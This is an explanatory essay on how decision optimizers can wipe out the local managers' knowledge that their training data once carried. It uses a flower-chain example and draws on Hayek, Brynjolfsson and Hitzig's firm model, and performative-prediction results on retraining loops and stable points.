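# Do AI optimizers erode the local judgments that produced their training data?

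## How local decisions become training data, and why that might stop working

Many organizations now use optimizers, software that turns predictions into recommended or automatic decisions for many people or sites, such as prices for every branch of a chain, staffing for every warehouse shift, or treatment suggestions for every patient on a ward. The predictions usually come from records of decisions that people made separately and of what followed. Once those people start to follow the optimizer, new records reflect the optimizer's own choices, and the information that each person used to add may drop out of the data. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) raised this concern for medicine, where clinicians who act on an imperfect model change the future data, but it applies equally to a chain of shops.

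### One hundred shops

Suppose a chain has 100 shops, and each manager decides every week how many bouquets to order and what to charge. A bouquet costs the shop $4, sells for $10 and wilts by the weekend. In an ordinary week, 40 customers want one. About one week in ten, a nearby event, such as a school graduation, raises that to 70. The managers hear about these events from their customers, so they order 70 in those weeks and 40 in the rest. In a typical week, ten shops have an event.

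Head office records each shop's order, price and number sold every week. The records don't mention the graduation, but they show its effect in a week when the shop ordered 70 and sold 70. Head office then trains a model to forecast sales from location, season, weather and past sales. None of those inputs distinguishes a graduation week from any other, so the model forecasts the average, 43, and head office tells every manager to order 43.

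Ninety shops now sell 40 bouquets and throw three away. The ten shops with an event sell all 43 and each turn away 27 customers, whom the tills don't record. Average recorded sales are 40.3. When head office retrains the model on records made after its deployment, the recommendation drops to 40, and from then on every shop orders and sells 40.

| Typical week, whole chain | Managers decide | First model | After retraining |
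|---|---|---|---|
| Order in a shop without an event | 40 | 43 | 40 |
| Order in a shop with an event | 70 | 43 | 40 |
| Bouquets sold | 4,300 | 4,030 | 4,000 |
| Bouquets thrown away | 0 | 270 | 0 |
| Customers turned away | 0 | 270 | 300 |

In the first round, a careful analyst could notice that ten shops had sold out and adjust those shops' figures upward. By the second round, all 100 shops sell out every week, so that clue is useless. The old order of 70 was an independent signal, meaning information in a record that the model's own earlier output did not produce, and the record loses that signal when a manager copies an order of 40 from a screen.

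### The judgment, the information, the record and the outcome

The local judgment is the manager's decision to order 70, which she took partly on information that head office did not have. The information behind it is what she heard over the counter. The record is the line in the database. The outcome is what happened in the neighborhood, where 70 people wanted flowers and either got them or did not. Everyday talk runs these together, as when a company boasts that its model has learned what its managers know. Training recovers only as much of the managers' knowledge as their decisions happened to leave in the database. (Whether head office could ever collect the rest is a question that the economist Friedrich Hayek made famous.)

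It helps to distinguish them because a company can lose one and keep another. A manager who accepts the recommendation of 40 may still know about the graduation. Her knowledge no longer reaches the database, but it would if the ordering screen had a box where she could type "graduation, Friday". If after two years of copying the screen she no longer asks customers about their plans, she won't have that information to enter.

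Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, make similar distinctions more formally. They separate a person's underlying attributes, measurable features, the outcome and the decision, and treat both features and outcomes as imperfect proxies for the attributes. A footnote adds that human deciders may use outside information that the model lacks. They classify feedback loops by the part of the process that the decision affects, and at least two of their types occur in the flower shops. In an "ML model feedback loop", the decision determines which data are collected. A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan, and a shop that stocks 40 bouquets and sells out doesn't learn how many more customers wanted one. In an "outcome feedback loop", the decision changes the outcome, as when a higher interest rate makes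 a borrower more likely to default or a higher price puts a buyer off. They conclude that loops can either reinforce or reduce a model's biases, so finding a loop doesn't by itself show that something has gone wrong.

Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, describe a feedback loop in the recommendation systems of online platforms. Users' choices make up the training data, the trained system influences their next choices, and those choices feed the next round of training. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, finds feedback loops common in product recommendation and medical diagnostics and less prevalent in weather prediction. This is to be expected, because a forecast of rain does not affect the rain. The effect of a prediction on the outcome or data it predicts is called performativity.

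### The argument in six steps

The worry about optimizers is a chain of claims, each of which someone could check.

1. The records hold information that the model cannot get elsewhere. This fails if a model trained without the managers' orders forecasts sales as well as a model trained with them.
2. The optimizer replaces or shapes the decisions. A reader can reject this wherever managers' orders stay as far from the recommendation as they were before anyone showed it to them.
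3. New records therefore hold less independent information. The sign of failure is that a manager's order still helps to predict sales after one has taken the recommendation into account.
4. The world changes, so the model needs fresh information. If a model that nobody has updated for years still forecasts well in shops that do not use it, the step is wrong.
5. No other source supplies that information. School calendars, or a few shops that go on ordering without the model, would refute this by restoring the forecasts for event weeks.
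6. So accuracy falls. It has not fallen if shops with the model keep matching comparable shops without it, year after year.

Step 2 has the clearest evidence, at least in retail. Amazon moved demand forecasts, ordering and price negotiations from its retail staff to algorithms under an initiative called "hands off the wheel". The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported a case very like the graduation. When a brand told Amazon about a coming marketing blitz, a manager could override the system and order more than it forecast. Overrides were easy at first, but later managers had to justify each one, and the company increasingly discouraged them as the machines "proved their precision". TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters* dates the change to 2015, when senior leaders set high targets for the share of actions staff should leave entirely to the system. If the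 forecasts did become more precise as managers withdrew, that counts against step 6 over those years, though neither account explains how Amazon measured precision.

Other retailers are also bringing optimizers into these decisions. In September 2026, Stroh (2026) reported in *Dollar General deploys AI across distribution centers, stores* that the discount chain uses one supplier's platform to manage ordering schedules, lead times and fulfillment. Two weeks later, Stroh (2026) reported in *Macy's rolls out AI inventory replenishment tool* that the department store was moving an AI restocking forecast from pilot to broader use. Neither report covers how often local staff depart from the recommendations, so step 3 remains open.

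Few people who run such systems would dispute step 4. Cloudera Fast Forward's *Concept Drift*, a software vendor's research report, observes that most models stay fixed while the behavior they describe keeps changing. Its example is the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on businesses that manage inventory by algorithm.

Steps 3 and 5 are harder to settle, partly because the necessary data rarely exist. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that the available datasets typically show what users chose but not the recommendations they saw first, and that outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain. The flower shops' records have the same gap, since an order of 40 looks identical whether the manager thought about it for an hour or clicked "accept". Pedreschi and colleagues argue that to measure the loop, researchers need data on the recommendation, the person's reaction and the retraining at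 each turn.

### Three yardsticks for accuracy

Whether step 6 is true depends on the measure. The first is how closely the forecast matches the database. The retrained flower model is perfect by this measure, since it forecasts 40 and the database shows 40 in every shop. The second is how closely the forecast matches what actually happened, including what nobody recorded. Here the model is exact in 90 shops and 30 customers too low in each of the other ten. The third compares the results with what would have happened without the model. The chain sells 300 fewer bouquets a week than its managers would have sold, at a cost of $1,800 in margin.

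A model can forecast sales accurately and still set the wrong price. Suppose a rival florist raises its prices, and a manager sees that her 40 regulars would now pay $12 as readily as $10. The model keeps the price at $10 and forecasts 40 sales. All 40 regulars buy, so the forecast matches both the record and the outcome, but the shop takes in $400 instead of the $480 it would have taken in at the manager's price.

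In most routine testing, developers set some records aside, train the model on the rest, and score it on the records they set aside. This guards against a model that has merely memorized its training data, but not against one that has influenced all the records, including those set aside. In *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, Khritankov (2021) simulated a service that estimates house prices, starting from 30 percent of a well-known dataset of Boston homes. Each simulated user either ignored the estimate and paid the original price, or adopted a price close to the estimate. The new prices replaced the oldest ones in the data, and the service retrained at regular intervals. Its R², the share of the variation in prices that the model accounts for, climbed toward a perfect 1.0 on records it had not trained on. A simple linear model started with a lower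 score than a more flexible one and overtook it after several rounds, though neither had learned anything new about houses.

How far R² rose depended on how many users followed the model's estimate. When fewer than half did, R² sometimes stopped short of 1.0 or even fell, because the users' random departures from the estimate added noise. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, later gave conditions under which a model's measured errors shrink to nothing, and others under which they spread without limit. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, also found that in a theoretical housing market, an algorithm underestimates its own error while sale prices drift from the value that homes would have had without it. These results come from simulation and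 theory, but Khritankov suggests a practical check, which is to monitor a simple baseline model after deployment. Its score should not improve by itself, so a steady rise points to a feedback loop.

Old records cannot supply the other two yardsticks either, even when no model has influenced them. Schmitt (2026) proves this for financial markets in *Algometrics*, using a one-line model. In it, the next price movement is the sum of a part that history predicts, β times the action that traders take on the forecast, and noise. Before deployment, the action is zero in every record, so every value of β fits the data equally well. The forecast's error after deployment depends on β, so collecting more of the same records does not help estimate that error.

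Trading on forecasts can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a bold forecast uses a signal at full strength and a cautious one uses a quarter of it. On passive records, the bold forecast has no avoidable error and the cautious one has an average squared error of about 0.56, in units of the signal's variance. If trading on a forecast pushes the price against it by the forecast's full size, the bold forecast's error rises to 1 and the cautious one's falls to 0.25. Schmitt proposes varying the actions, for instance at random, so that their effect shows up in the data.

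For the third yardstick, a company needs a holdout, a set of cases that it deliberately decides without the system. This is different from the held-out records that developers use for testing. A holdout of ten flower shops would have exposed the missing 300 sales within weeks.

It might also have shown that the model was right, because real managers are not as good as the ones in the example. Suppose they foresee only half the events and add four bouquets to all their other orders out of caution. The flat order of 40 then earns the chain about $420 a week more than they do. Something similar happened at an aluminum retailer. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer modeled each salesperson from that person's past pricing, then ran a field experiment that showed salespeople their own model's price while they were quoting. Profit rose "despite the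 loss of private salesperson information", because the recommendations evened out biases that varied over time. According to a summary from Columbia Business School, automation did best on common orders from repeat customers, while complex orders and new customers benefited from a person. The models had learned from prices that the salespeople set before they saw any advice, so the experiment shows a benefit in the first round of the loop but doesn't test later rounds.

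Companies do not always want the comparison that a holdout provides. In 2026 Business Insider obtained internal Amazon documents about software that assigns warehouse workers to tasks. Some managers kept overriding it. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, managers complained that it missed urgent needs and differences between workers. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自動化遇阻* (2026), in Chinese, reports an argument from one document that without enforcement Amazon could not truly measure the algorithm's accuracy. This is partly right, because nobody can see the results of a plan that managers do not carry out. But if Amazon enforced the plan in every warehouse, it could not see what the managers would have achieved. Amazon disputes the story's premise, and its spokesperson said the test covers a few US warehouses and managers still make the final decision.

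### How this differs from model collapse

This problem differs from model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as the decline of generative models as developers train each generation on more and more AI-generated data. The best-known finding, by Shumailov and colleagues in 2024, is that indiscriminate training on model output removes the rare cases at the edges of the original distribution. Pedreschi and colleagues extend the term to any recommender that deteriorates as it and its users influence each other, but the narrower sense is the usual one.

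In model collapse, the training data come from the model itself. A flower shop's records still contain outside information, because real customers decide whether to buy. But the records no longer reflect the manager's judgment or show what would have happened at a different order or price.

The remedies differ too. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that avoiding collapse requires a non-negligible share of real data, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that developers can avoid it by keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it. Keeping the old records would also help the flower chain, but only until the neighborhoods change, because ten years of managers' orders contain no information about a school that opens next year.

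Unlike model collapse, the loss of local judgment does not require retraining. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on how AI affects a community's language, contrasts the closed technical loop of model collapse with an open social loop that can have consequences without any retraining. Even if the flower chain never updated its first model, its managers could lose the habit of asking customers about their plans.

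## Can a central model hold what local people know?

The manager's order of 70 bouquets adds something to the database only if head office could not have worked out the number another way. Economists debated a much larger version of this question between the world wars, when they disagreed about whether a central authority could run an economy. Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership there would be no real prices for machines and factories, so planners could not allocate them sensibly. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked how the board would get that information.

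### Hayek's "man on the spot"

Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge, which a panel of experts might collectively hold, from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place." For example, a shipper makes a living from steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, an estate agent knows which opportunities exist at the moment, and someone in a factory knows that a machine is standing idle. Each of these people knows only part of the whole, and their beliefs often contradict each other.

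Hayek had two reasons for thinking that a central planner could not obtain local knowledge. First, planners work from statistics, which have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, even though those differences may decide what to do in a particular case. Second, conditions change too quickly for a board to collect all this knowledge and then issue orders. He held that economic problems arise only because things change, and that national totals look steady only because people make small adjustments every day, as when one supplier steps in because another has failed to deliver.

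He therefore wanted to leave the final decisions to the "man on the spot." That person still needs information from elsewhere, and Hayek thought prices could provide it. If a tin mine closes, a can maker needs to know that tin is scarcer but not why, and the higher price is enough. A florist can likewise follow the number on an ordering screen without knowing the reasons behind it. But the price of tin rises because people who knew about the mine acted on what they knew, while the number on the florist's screen doesn't draw on anyone's knowledge of the graduation.

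The argument about statistics is weaker now than it was in 1945. The flower chain keeps a separate record for each shop each week, so nobody has to average the shops together before training a model. The records also contain traces of what the managers knew, such as an order of 70, but only while the managers keep deciding what to order. Ova (2026) argues in *Crisis without Collapse* that modern algorithms have weakened the old objection that planners could not do the calculations for a whole economy, but not the objection that they could not get truthful information.

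Hayek's argument also leaves room for central decisions. He wrote that others can use a person's knowledge only if the decisions that depend on it are left to him "or are made with his active coöperation." A manager could cooperate in this way by typing "graduation, Friday" into a box on an ordering screen. She would have to keep supplying what she knows, but she would not have to make the final decision.

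AI has revived the socialist calculation debate. INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) reports that the newspaper's commentator Martin Sandbu argued in August 2026 that recent advances overturn the debate's assumptions and make a socialist economy possible. Others disagree, including Boettke and Giguère, who argue in *Markets and Machines* that even AI cannot replace the process by which markets discover information. A chain of shops is an easier case than a national economy, because its head office already has the authority to issue orders and only has to decide whether to use it.

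### Two cafés and a headquarters

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) turns Hayek's argument into a model of a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a franchise. Each café has a physical asset, such as the premises and ovens, and an information asset, which is what its manager knows about the neighborhood. The physical asset produces nothing without that information.

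The parties first agree on who will own the assets. Each then puts effort into something no contract can specify in advance, such as mastering the food a neighborhood likes. Finally, they earn money together and bargain over how to divide it. In the model, they divide it by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution across all the orders in which the parties could have joined the venture. A manager who could earn something alone therefore gets more than one who would walk away with nothing. Ownership determines what each party could earn without the others, and so how much of the reward for its own effort it can expect to keep.

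The result depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more a party's effort is worth when both cafés operate under joint direction than when only one does. The manager's autonomy, α, is the share of her effort's value, from 0 to 1, that she could realize without headquarters.

Suppose a manager spends an extra week learning local tastes, which adds $600 to what she and headquarters can earn together from her café. If α is 0.2, she could earn $120 of that alone. The Shapley value gives her a third of what her week adds when all three parties take part, plus a sixth of what it adds when only she and headquarters do, plus half of what it adds when she works alone. The first amount is the same whoever owns the cafés, so only the other two affect the comparison.

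| Arrangement | Her sixth, with headquarters | Her half, alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager owns her café | $100 | $60 | $160 |
| Headquarters owns both cafés, but her knowledge cannot move | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Headquarters owns both and can take over the knowledge, λ = 1.5 | $150 | $0 | $150 |
| Headquarters owns both and can take over the knowledge, λ = 1.8 | $180 | $0 | $180 |

When knowledge cannot be transferred, the model reproduces Hayek's conclusion. Headquarters can't run the second café without its manager's knowledge, so owning both cafés brings no coordination gain. The first manager also loses the $60 that came from being able to operate alone. Headquarters has no more reason to make an effort than before, and the managers have less, so the total surplus is higher when the managers own their cafés.

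AI changes this if it turns the manager's knowledge into something that headquarters can own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways that happens: AI makes written records easier to find and use, it uses the traces people leave at work to extract skills they can't easily put into words, and it finds patterns that no person could have listed. They suggest that a shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but that Walmart can now reverse that advantage by analyzing its till data.

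Headquarters can then hold both the premises and the knowledge and collect the coordination gain. The manager's sixth grows by the factor λ, but she loses her half. Her incentive is stronger under headquarters when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. In the example, this threshold is 1.6. It would be 2.5 if she could earn half of the value alone. Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so above the threshold every party tries harder and central ownership produces more. Below the threshold, central ownership may still produce more if the extra effort from headquarters is worth more than the effort the managers no longer make.

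The two-café model assumes that headquarters can cope with everything it owns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then drop that assumption and let headquarters handle only K of N shops. For managers in similar positions, central ownership is now better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 flower shops and α still at 0.2, a head office that can handle all of them needs a coordination gain of about 1.2. If it can handle only 50, it needs 2.4, and at 20 it needs 6, so each manager's effort would have to be worth six times as much under joint direction. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise this capacity, K, because models can read far more at once than a person can and look up the rest. Each increase in K lowers the coordination gain required.

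### Cookies and satellites

Their historical cases predate modern machine learning. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields ran its shops from an expert system at headquarters, which used live forecasts of customer traffic to prescribe when to mix dough, which varieties to promote, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart began linking its stores to its head office in Bentonville by private satellite in 1987. By 1991 its software was generating each store's replenishment orders, while category managers at headquarters chose which items each store would carry and in what quantities.

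These cases support step 2 of the argument, that optimizers replace or shape local decisions, and they show that this happened with much cruder tools than today's. They are weaker evidence for step 1, that the records hold information the model can't get elsewhere. Both systems seem to have run mainly on customer traffic and sales data, which managers did not produce. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also don't compare the chains with shops whose managers kept their discretion, so a reader can't tell what either chain gained in coordination or lost in local knowledge.

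They also cite rising industry concentration. The four largest US retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today, and firms that spend heavily on information technology tend to grow larger. This fits the model, but mergers and cheap imports could also have contributed to the trend, and the authors caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

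Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several reasons why some decisions may stay local. People are still good at reading faces and voices. Rare situations leave little data to learn from, and some preferences are too idiosyncratic to predict. A distant controller can be too slow when milliseconds matter. The law may require a licensed human, and people may want one, as they do for a judge or a therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

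That expectation needs qualifying for rare situations. A better model can learn more from three past graduations than a worse one, but neither can learn from a graduation missing from the data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also allow that local decisions may have an advantage in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, though they treat such periods mainly as a feature of the transition to powerful AI. Hayek thought economic problems arose from change, so he would have said this exception covers most of them.

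### When headquarters has the secrets

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a formal reply to the paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb questions where the model puts the hard-to-copy knowledge. He argues that in a franchise, much of it is held by people at headquarters who understand marketing and supply chains, while a manual already spells out many of the local decisions. If AI makes that central knowledge easy to copy, a restaurant owner could forecast demand, plan stock and analyze customers without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb points to platforms such as Shopify, which give small sellers sophisticated tools but leave business decisions to them, and to how quickly ordinary people have taken up generative AI.

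Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that the logic of their model can also favor local managers if headquarters' own knowledge becomes transferable, though they think strong coordination gains would still pull decisions to the center. In the slides for their September talk, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), they answer the objection that AI can empower the periphery with "Maybe," then cite evidence that single AI agents beat complex groups of agents. That finding is about how to build software and has little bearing on whether an independent florist with a good forecasting tool can compete with a chain.

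The two sides disagree mainly about who will have access to strong AI and how large the gains from coordination are, and the answers probably differ by industry. Grocery stores that share trucks and suppliers gain a lot from joint management, while two florists at opposite ends of a city gain less. Goldfarb's version preserves local knowledge better than the centralized one, because an owner who keeps her profits still has a reason to know the neighborhood. But it doesn't guarantee independent judgment. If every independent florist buys and follows the same forecast, their orders will look as uniform as a chain's.

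### Stock and flow

Local knowledge can be a stock or a flow. A stock is knowledge that already exists, which headquarters can copy once. For example, the flower chain could ask every manager for the dates of nearby school graduations and add them to the forecast. A flow is knowledge that people keep producing because they go on making decisions and dealing with customers, as when a manager learned last week that a wedding venue had opened around the corner.

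In practice, local knowledge stays up to date because managers keep learning. Suppose a fifth of what they know goes stale each year, and they learn enough to replace it. If headquarters copies everything they know and they then stop learning, only about a third of the copy will still be accurate after five years. If they keep learning at half the old pace, the amount of up-to-date knowledge will eventually settle at half its old level.

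At the end of his essay, Hayek complained that economists who start by assuming that people know the facts leave out the process by which "knowledge is constantly communicated and acquired." *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, by the AI lab Thinking Machines, cites him in a similar argument against systems that take a snapshot of an organization's knowledge and replace it with a standard product. The company has a commercial interest in this view, since it builds tools for customers who want to adapt their own models, but its example of Toyota is useful. In 2014 Toyota put expert craftsmen back on its production lines so that they would go on developing their craft, reasoning that someone has to know enough to teach the machine. The company also concedes that AI needs no such help in chess or mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nobody holds hidden information.

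Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe two ways in which the supply of expertise could run out. In the "Codifier's Curse," senior professionals turn their experience into training data for the systems that will replace them. In the "Missing Junior Loop," firms automate the routine work through which beginners used to become experts. Both claims come from a theoretical model. The second relies on an old premise, that people acquire tacit knowledge by doing the work alongside someone more experienced. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) starts from the same premise.

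### Does the café model include the flow?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model runs only once. The parties choose owners, make their efforts and divide the money before anything a manager knows goes out of date. The information asset is a stock that exists from the start, and headquarters either can or can't take it over. The manager's effort to learn her neighborhood's tastes is the nearest thing to a flow, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't link this year's effort to next year's information asset. The conclusions below about the flow therefore extend their model and are not among their results.

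Suppose that this year's effort produces next year's knowledge. A manager who loses control while her knowledge stays with her has less reason to renew it, since her reward in the example falls from $160 to $100. But if headquarters can take over the knowledge and the coordination gain is above the line, her reward rises to $180, and she has more reason to keep learning than she had as an owner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that managers still have stronger incentives when they own their shops, but by their equations this is true only below the line, or for managers whose shops headquarters owns but can't handle. So the model does not support a general claim that centralization discourages local learning.

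The version in the slides is closer to that claim. It has a single entrepreneur and no coordination gain, so an entrepreneur who gives up both assets always has a weaker incentive to invest. Central ownership can still be the better choice, because the extra effort from headquarters may be worth more than the effort the entrepreneur withdraws. Centralizing could therefore raise a firm's profits this year while cutting off knowledge it will need later.

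The $180 also depends on an assumption that fits badly with AI that copies knowledge. In the model, if a manager leaves, headquarters keeps the knowledge it took over at the start but loses whatever she has learned since. An optimizer that trains on her decisions every week could capture much of that new knowledge too. If headquarters kept half of the new knowledge's value whether or not she stayed, her $180 would fall to $90, well below the $160 she had as an owner. Her third of what the whole venture gains would also halve, because by leaving she could take away only half as much. If headquarters kept all of the value, the bargaining would not reward her for learning.

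Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do expect a broader weakening of incentives, in which people with less bargaining power invest less in their own skills. The slides describe a self-reinforcing cycle of centralization and reduced human capital. This worries them mainly because they think democracy depends on an educated public. The same cycle would also reduce the information available to headquarters' own models. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) includes this link in a model of general knowledge, which depreciates unless people's efforts replenish it.

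The florist may be less vulnerable than the café owner. She draws a salary and never owned the shop, so she has no $60 fallback to lose. Much of what she knows also takes her no effort to learn, because customers mention the graduation while she wraps their flowers, so her knowledge could stay current for years after she stops setting the orders.

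## When a model's advice shapes its next training data

When a florist hears about a graduation but orders the number the model recommends, her knowledge doesn't enter the database. Whether this makes the chain's forecasts worse depends on what happens when head office retrains the model, which can correct an early mistake, preserve it or enlarge it.

Economists argued about this problem long before computer scientists did. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins with Oskar Morgenstern, who held in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would act on any authoritative forecast and so change the result. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose a forecast of 40% of the vote for a candidate leads to a result of 46%,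 and a forecast of 60% leads to 54%. If the result changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast in between must equal the result it causes, though their proof didn't provide a way to find it.

### The retraining loop

An earlier paper, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), brought the problem into machine learning by dropping the usual assumption that the data stay the same whichever model a company uses. Each possible model θ has its own data, D(θ), the records that would result from using it. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average error of model θ on the data that would result from using model φ.

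Repeated retraining means using a model, collecting the resulting data, choosing the model that fits those data best, and starting again. A stable point is a model that this procedure returns unchanged, so it minimizes Risk(θ, D(stable point)), the error of a model θ on the data that the stable point produces. A performative optimum minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)), the error of a model θ on the data that θ itself would produce.

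Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same formulas apply to a bank with two equally large groups of applicants. Without a model, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would default. The bank charges more interest where its model predicts more defaults. Every ten points the prediction is above 50% adds two points to the actual default rate, and every ten points below 50% subtracts two.

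| Model | Predicted default, first group | Actual default, first group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old records | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performative optimum | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining takes the bank from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and eventually to 75%, where the prediction and the result agree. The performative optimum exaggerates the risk. Its predictions are further from the actual rates, but they push the two groups apart, and outcomes are easier to predict in a group where nearly everyone defaults or nearly everyone repays. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A bank that minimized prediction error this way would make its riskier customers default more often than under any of the other models.

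Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε × κ < 1.

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The condition number, κ, depends on how the company scores errors, and it limits how far a shift in the data can move the best-fitting model. When εκ is below 1, each retraining changes the model by less than the one before. After k rounds, the distance to the stable point is at most (εκ)^k times the original distance. For a model that forecasts a single number and is scored by squared error, κ equals 1, so retraining converges if a one-unit change in the forecast moves the average outcome by less than one unit. In the bank it moves the outcome by 0.2 units, so three rounds nearly reach the stable point.

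If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below one half. The help always works, and nobody graduates without it. If the model predicts 0 for everyone, the school helps everyone, and everyone graduates. The retrained model then predicts 1, so nobody gets help and nobody graduates, and the next model predicts 0 again. This is an extreme case, but hospitals and schools often act on thresholds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where the chance of graduating jumps at the threshold for extra help.

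Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by choosing at random among several versions of a model. They produce the versions with a "no-regret" algorithm, whose average error over time approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps, is a no-regret algorithm when the errors have a suitable shape. They prove that a random mixture of these versions is stable, however people respond to the predictions. In the school, the versions' forecasts would end up just above and just below one half. About half the pupils would get help and graduate, and no other forecast would fit the resulting records better.

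Finding one stable model can be much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once the product εκ rises even slightly above 1, the general problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, which isn't expected to have a fast method. So a company with strong feedback can't count on a better search procedure to find a stable model, although particular cases may be easy.

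### Convergence is not accuracy

A stable point fits the data it produces, but it can still be a very bad model. The flower chain's retrained order of 40 bouquets is a stable point, even though it makes the chain turn away 300 customers a week.

It is also one of many. If a software fault cut the order to 25, every shop would sell 25, and the next model would forecast 25. The same would happen with any order from 0 to 40. Each of these models has no error on its own records, so each is also a performative optimum by that measure. Customers can correct a forecast that is too high by not buying, but they can't correct one that is too low. Airlines that use past bookings to decide how many seats to hold back can get caught in a similar spiral.

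Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a company sees there don't contradict its model. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out a practical reason why companies might stop at one anyway. A company can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it once and seeing whether it changes, but to confirm that it is optimal, the company would have to know how people would have reacted to every other model.

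Perdomo and colleagues show that, under somewhat different conditions on the measure of error, every stable point lies close to every performative optimum, and the gap shrinks in proportion to the sensitivity ε. In the bank example, the two models are eight points apart and differ little in error. But this guarantee concerns error on the records, so it doesn't help the flower chain, where the records leave out the customers who matter. It also weakens as feedback grows. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case in *Outside the Echo Chamber* where retraining converges to the worst model available whenever εκ is between one half and 1.

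A florist could run into this problem when deciding how many shelves to give to orchids. Her profit, in hundreds of dollars, is the orchids' popularity times the number of shelves, minus half the square of the number of shelves. Orchids become more popular when customers see more of them, and their popularity settles at three-quarters of the number of shelves. With four shelves, popularity is 3 and profit is $400. An optimizer that assumes popularity will stay at 3 regardless of the number of shelves calculates that three shelves would be best. Popularity then falls to 2.25, so the optimizer cuts the shelves again, and this repeats until there are no shelves and no profit. Eight shelves would have earned $1,600 once popularity settled.

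Calibration, a common check on probability forecasts, doesn't settle the matter either. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a company can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, no matter how its predictions affect outcomes. He also showed that these predictions may explain none of the differences in outcomes between cases. Suppose a music platform is so influential that each song becomes a hit with exactly the probability the platform predicts. If it predicts 50% for every song, about half become hits, so its forecasts are calibrated but useless for telling songs apart. It could have been right about every song by predicting 100% for some and 0% for the rest.

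### A signal that outlasts the feedback

These results leave open what retraining does when the records still contain some outside information. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, answers this for a simple kind of feedback. He assumes that the average outcome has two parts, one of which doesn't depend on the model. His example is a video platform. How long people watch a video depends partly on its quality, and partly on the platform's own prediction, because the platform gives more prominent places to videos that it expects people to watch. Quality is the stable signal. Its weight is α, the weight of the current model is β, and the best-fitting new model is

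new model = α × signal + β × old model.

Subtracting the fixed point from both sides shows that each round multiplies the remaining distance by β. If β is between −1 and 1, the model therefore settles at

α / (1 − β) × signal.

Suppose the true value is 100 and the first model's estimate is 150. In each column below, α and β add to 1, so the fixed point equals the true value whenever α is above zero.

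| Retraining rounds | α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | α = 0.05, β = 0.95 | α = 0, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 1 | 125 | 147.5 | 150 |
| 2 | 112.5 | 145.1 | 150 |
| 5 | 101.6 | 138.7 | 150 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 129.9 | 150 |

With equal weights, the error halves every round. When the signal has a weight of 5%, about 30 of the original 50 points of error remain after ten rounds, and it takes about 45 rounds to get within five points. With no signal, the error never shrinks.

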